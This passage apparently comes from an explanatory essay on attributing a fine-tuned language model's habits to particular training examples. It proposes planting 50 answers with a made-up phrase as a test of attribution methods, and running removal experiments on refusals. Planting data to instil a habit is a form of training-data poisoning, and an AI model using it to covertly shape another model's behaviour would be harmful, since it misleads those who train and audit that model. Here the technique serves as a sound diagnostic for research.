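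A researcher could separate several explanations by planting a habit that the starting model cannot have. For example, she could write 50 answers that tell upset users their feelings are "seaworthy" and add them to the 25,000 training examples. If the trained model adopts the phrase, she knows that those 50 answers taught it. She can then check whether each method finds them, and whether removing the 10% of examples it ranks highest eliminates the phrase. If a method passes this test, it can find a rare cause, so its failure with "your feelings are valid" would more likely be due to redundancy or to what the model had learned in mid-training. There is no reason to look for a deeper explanation of that failure if the method also misses the planted answers, since it may simply be bad at finding causes.

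The developer with 200 pairs can run all of these experiments. She should first ask the starting model the process question a few hundred times, which requires no training. She could then train it on the 100 everyday requests alone. If it now refuses the question, the violent prompts are not needed to produce the refusal, and she should find out who wrote the helpful answers. If it does not refuse, she could add ten randomly chosen refusals to the training data, and repeat this with several different sets of ten. If nearly every set brings the refusals back, no list of ten blamed pairs could have passed a removal test, however good the ranking.
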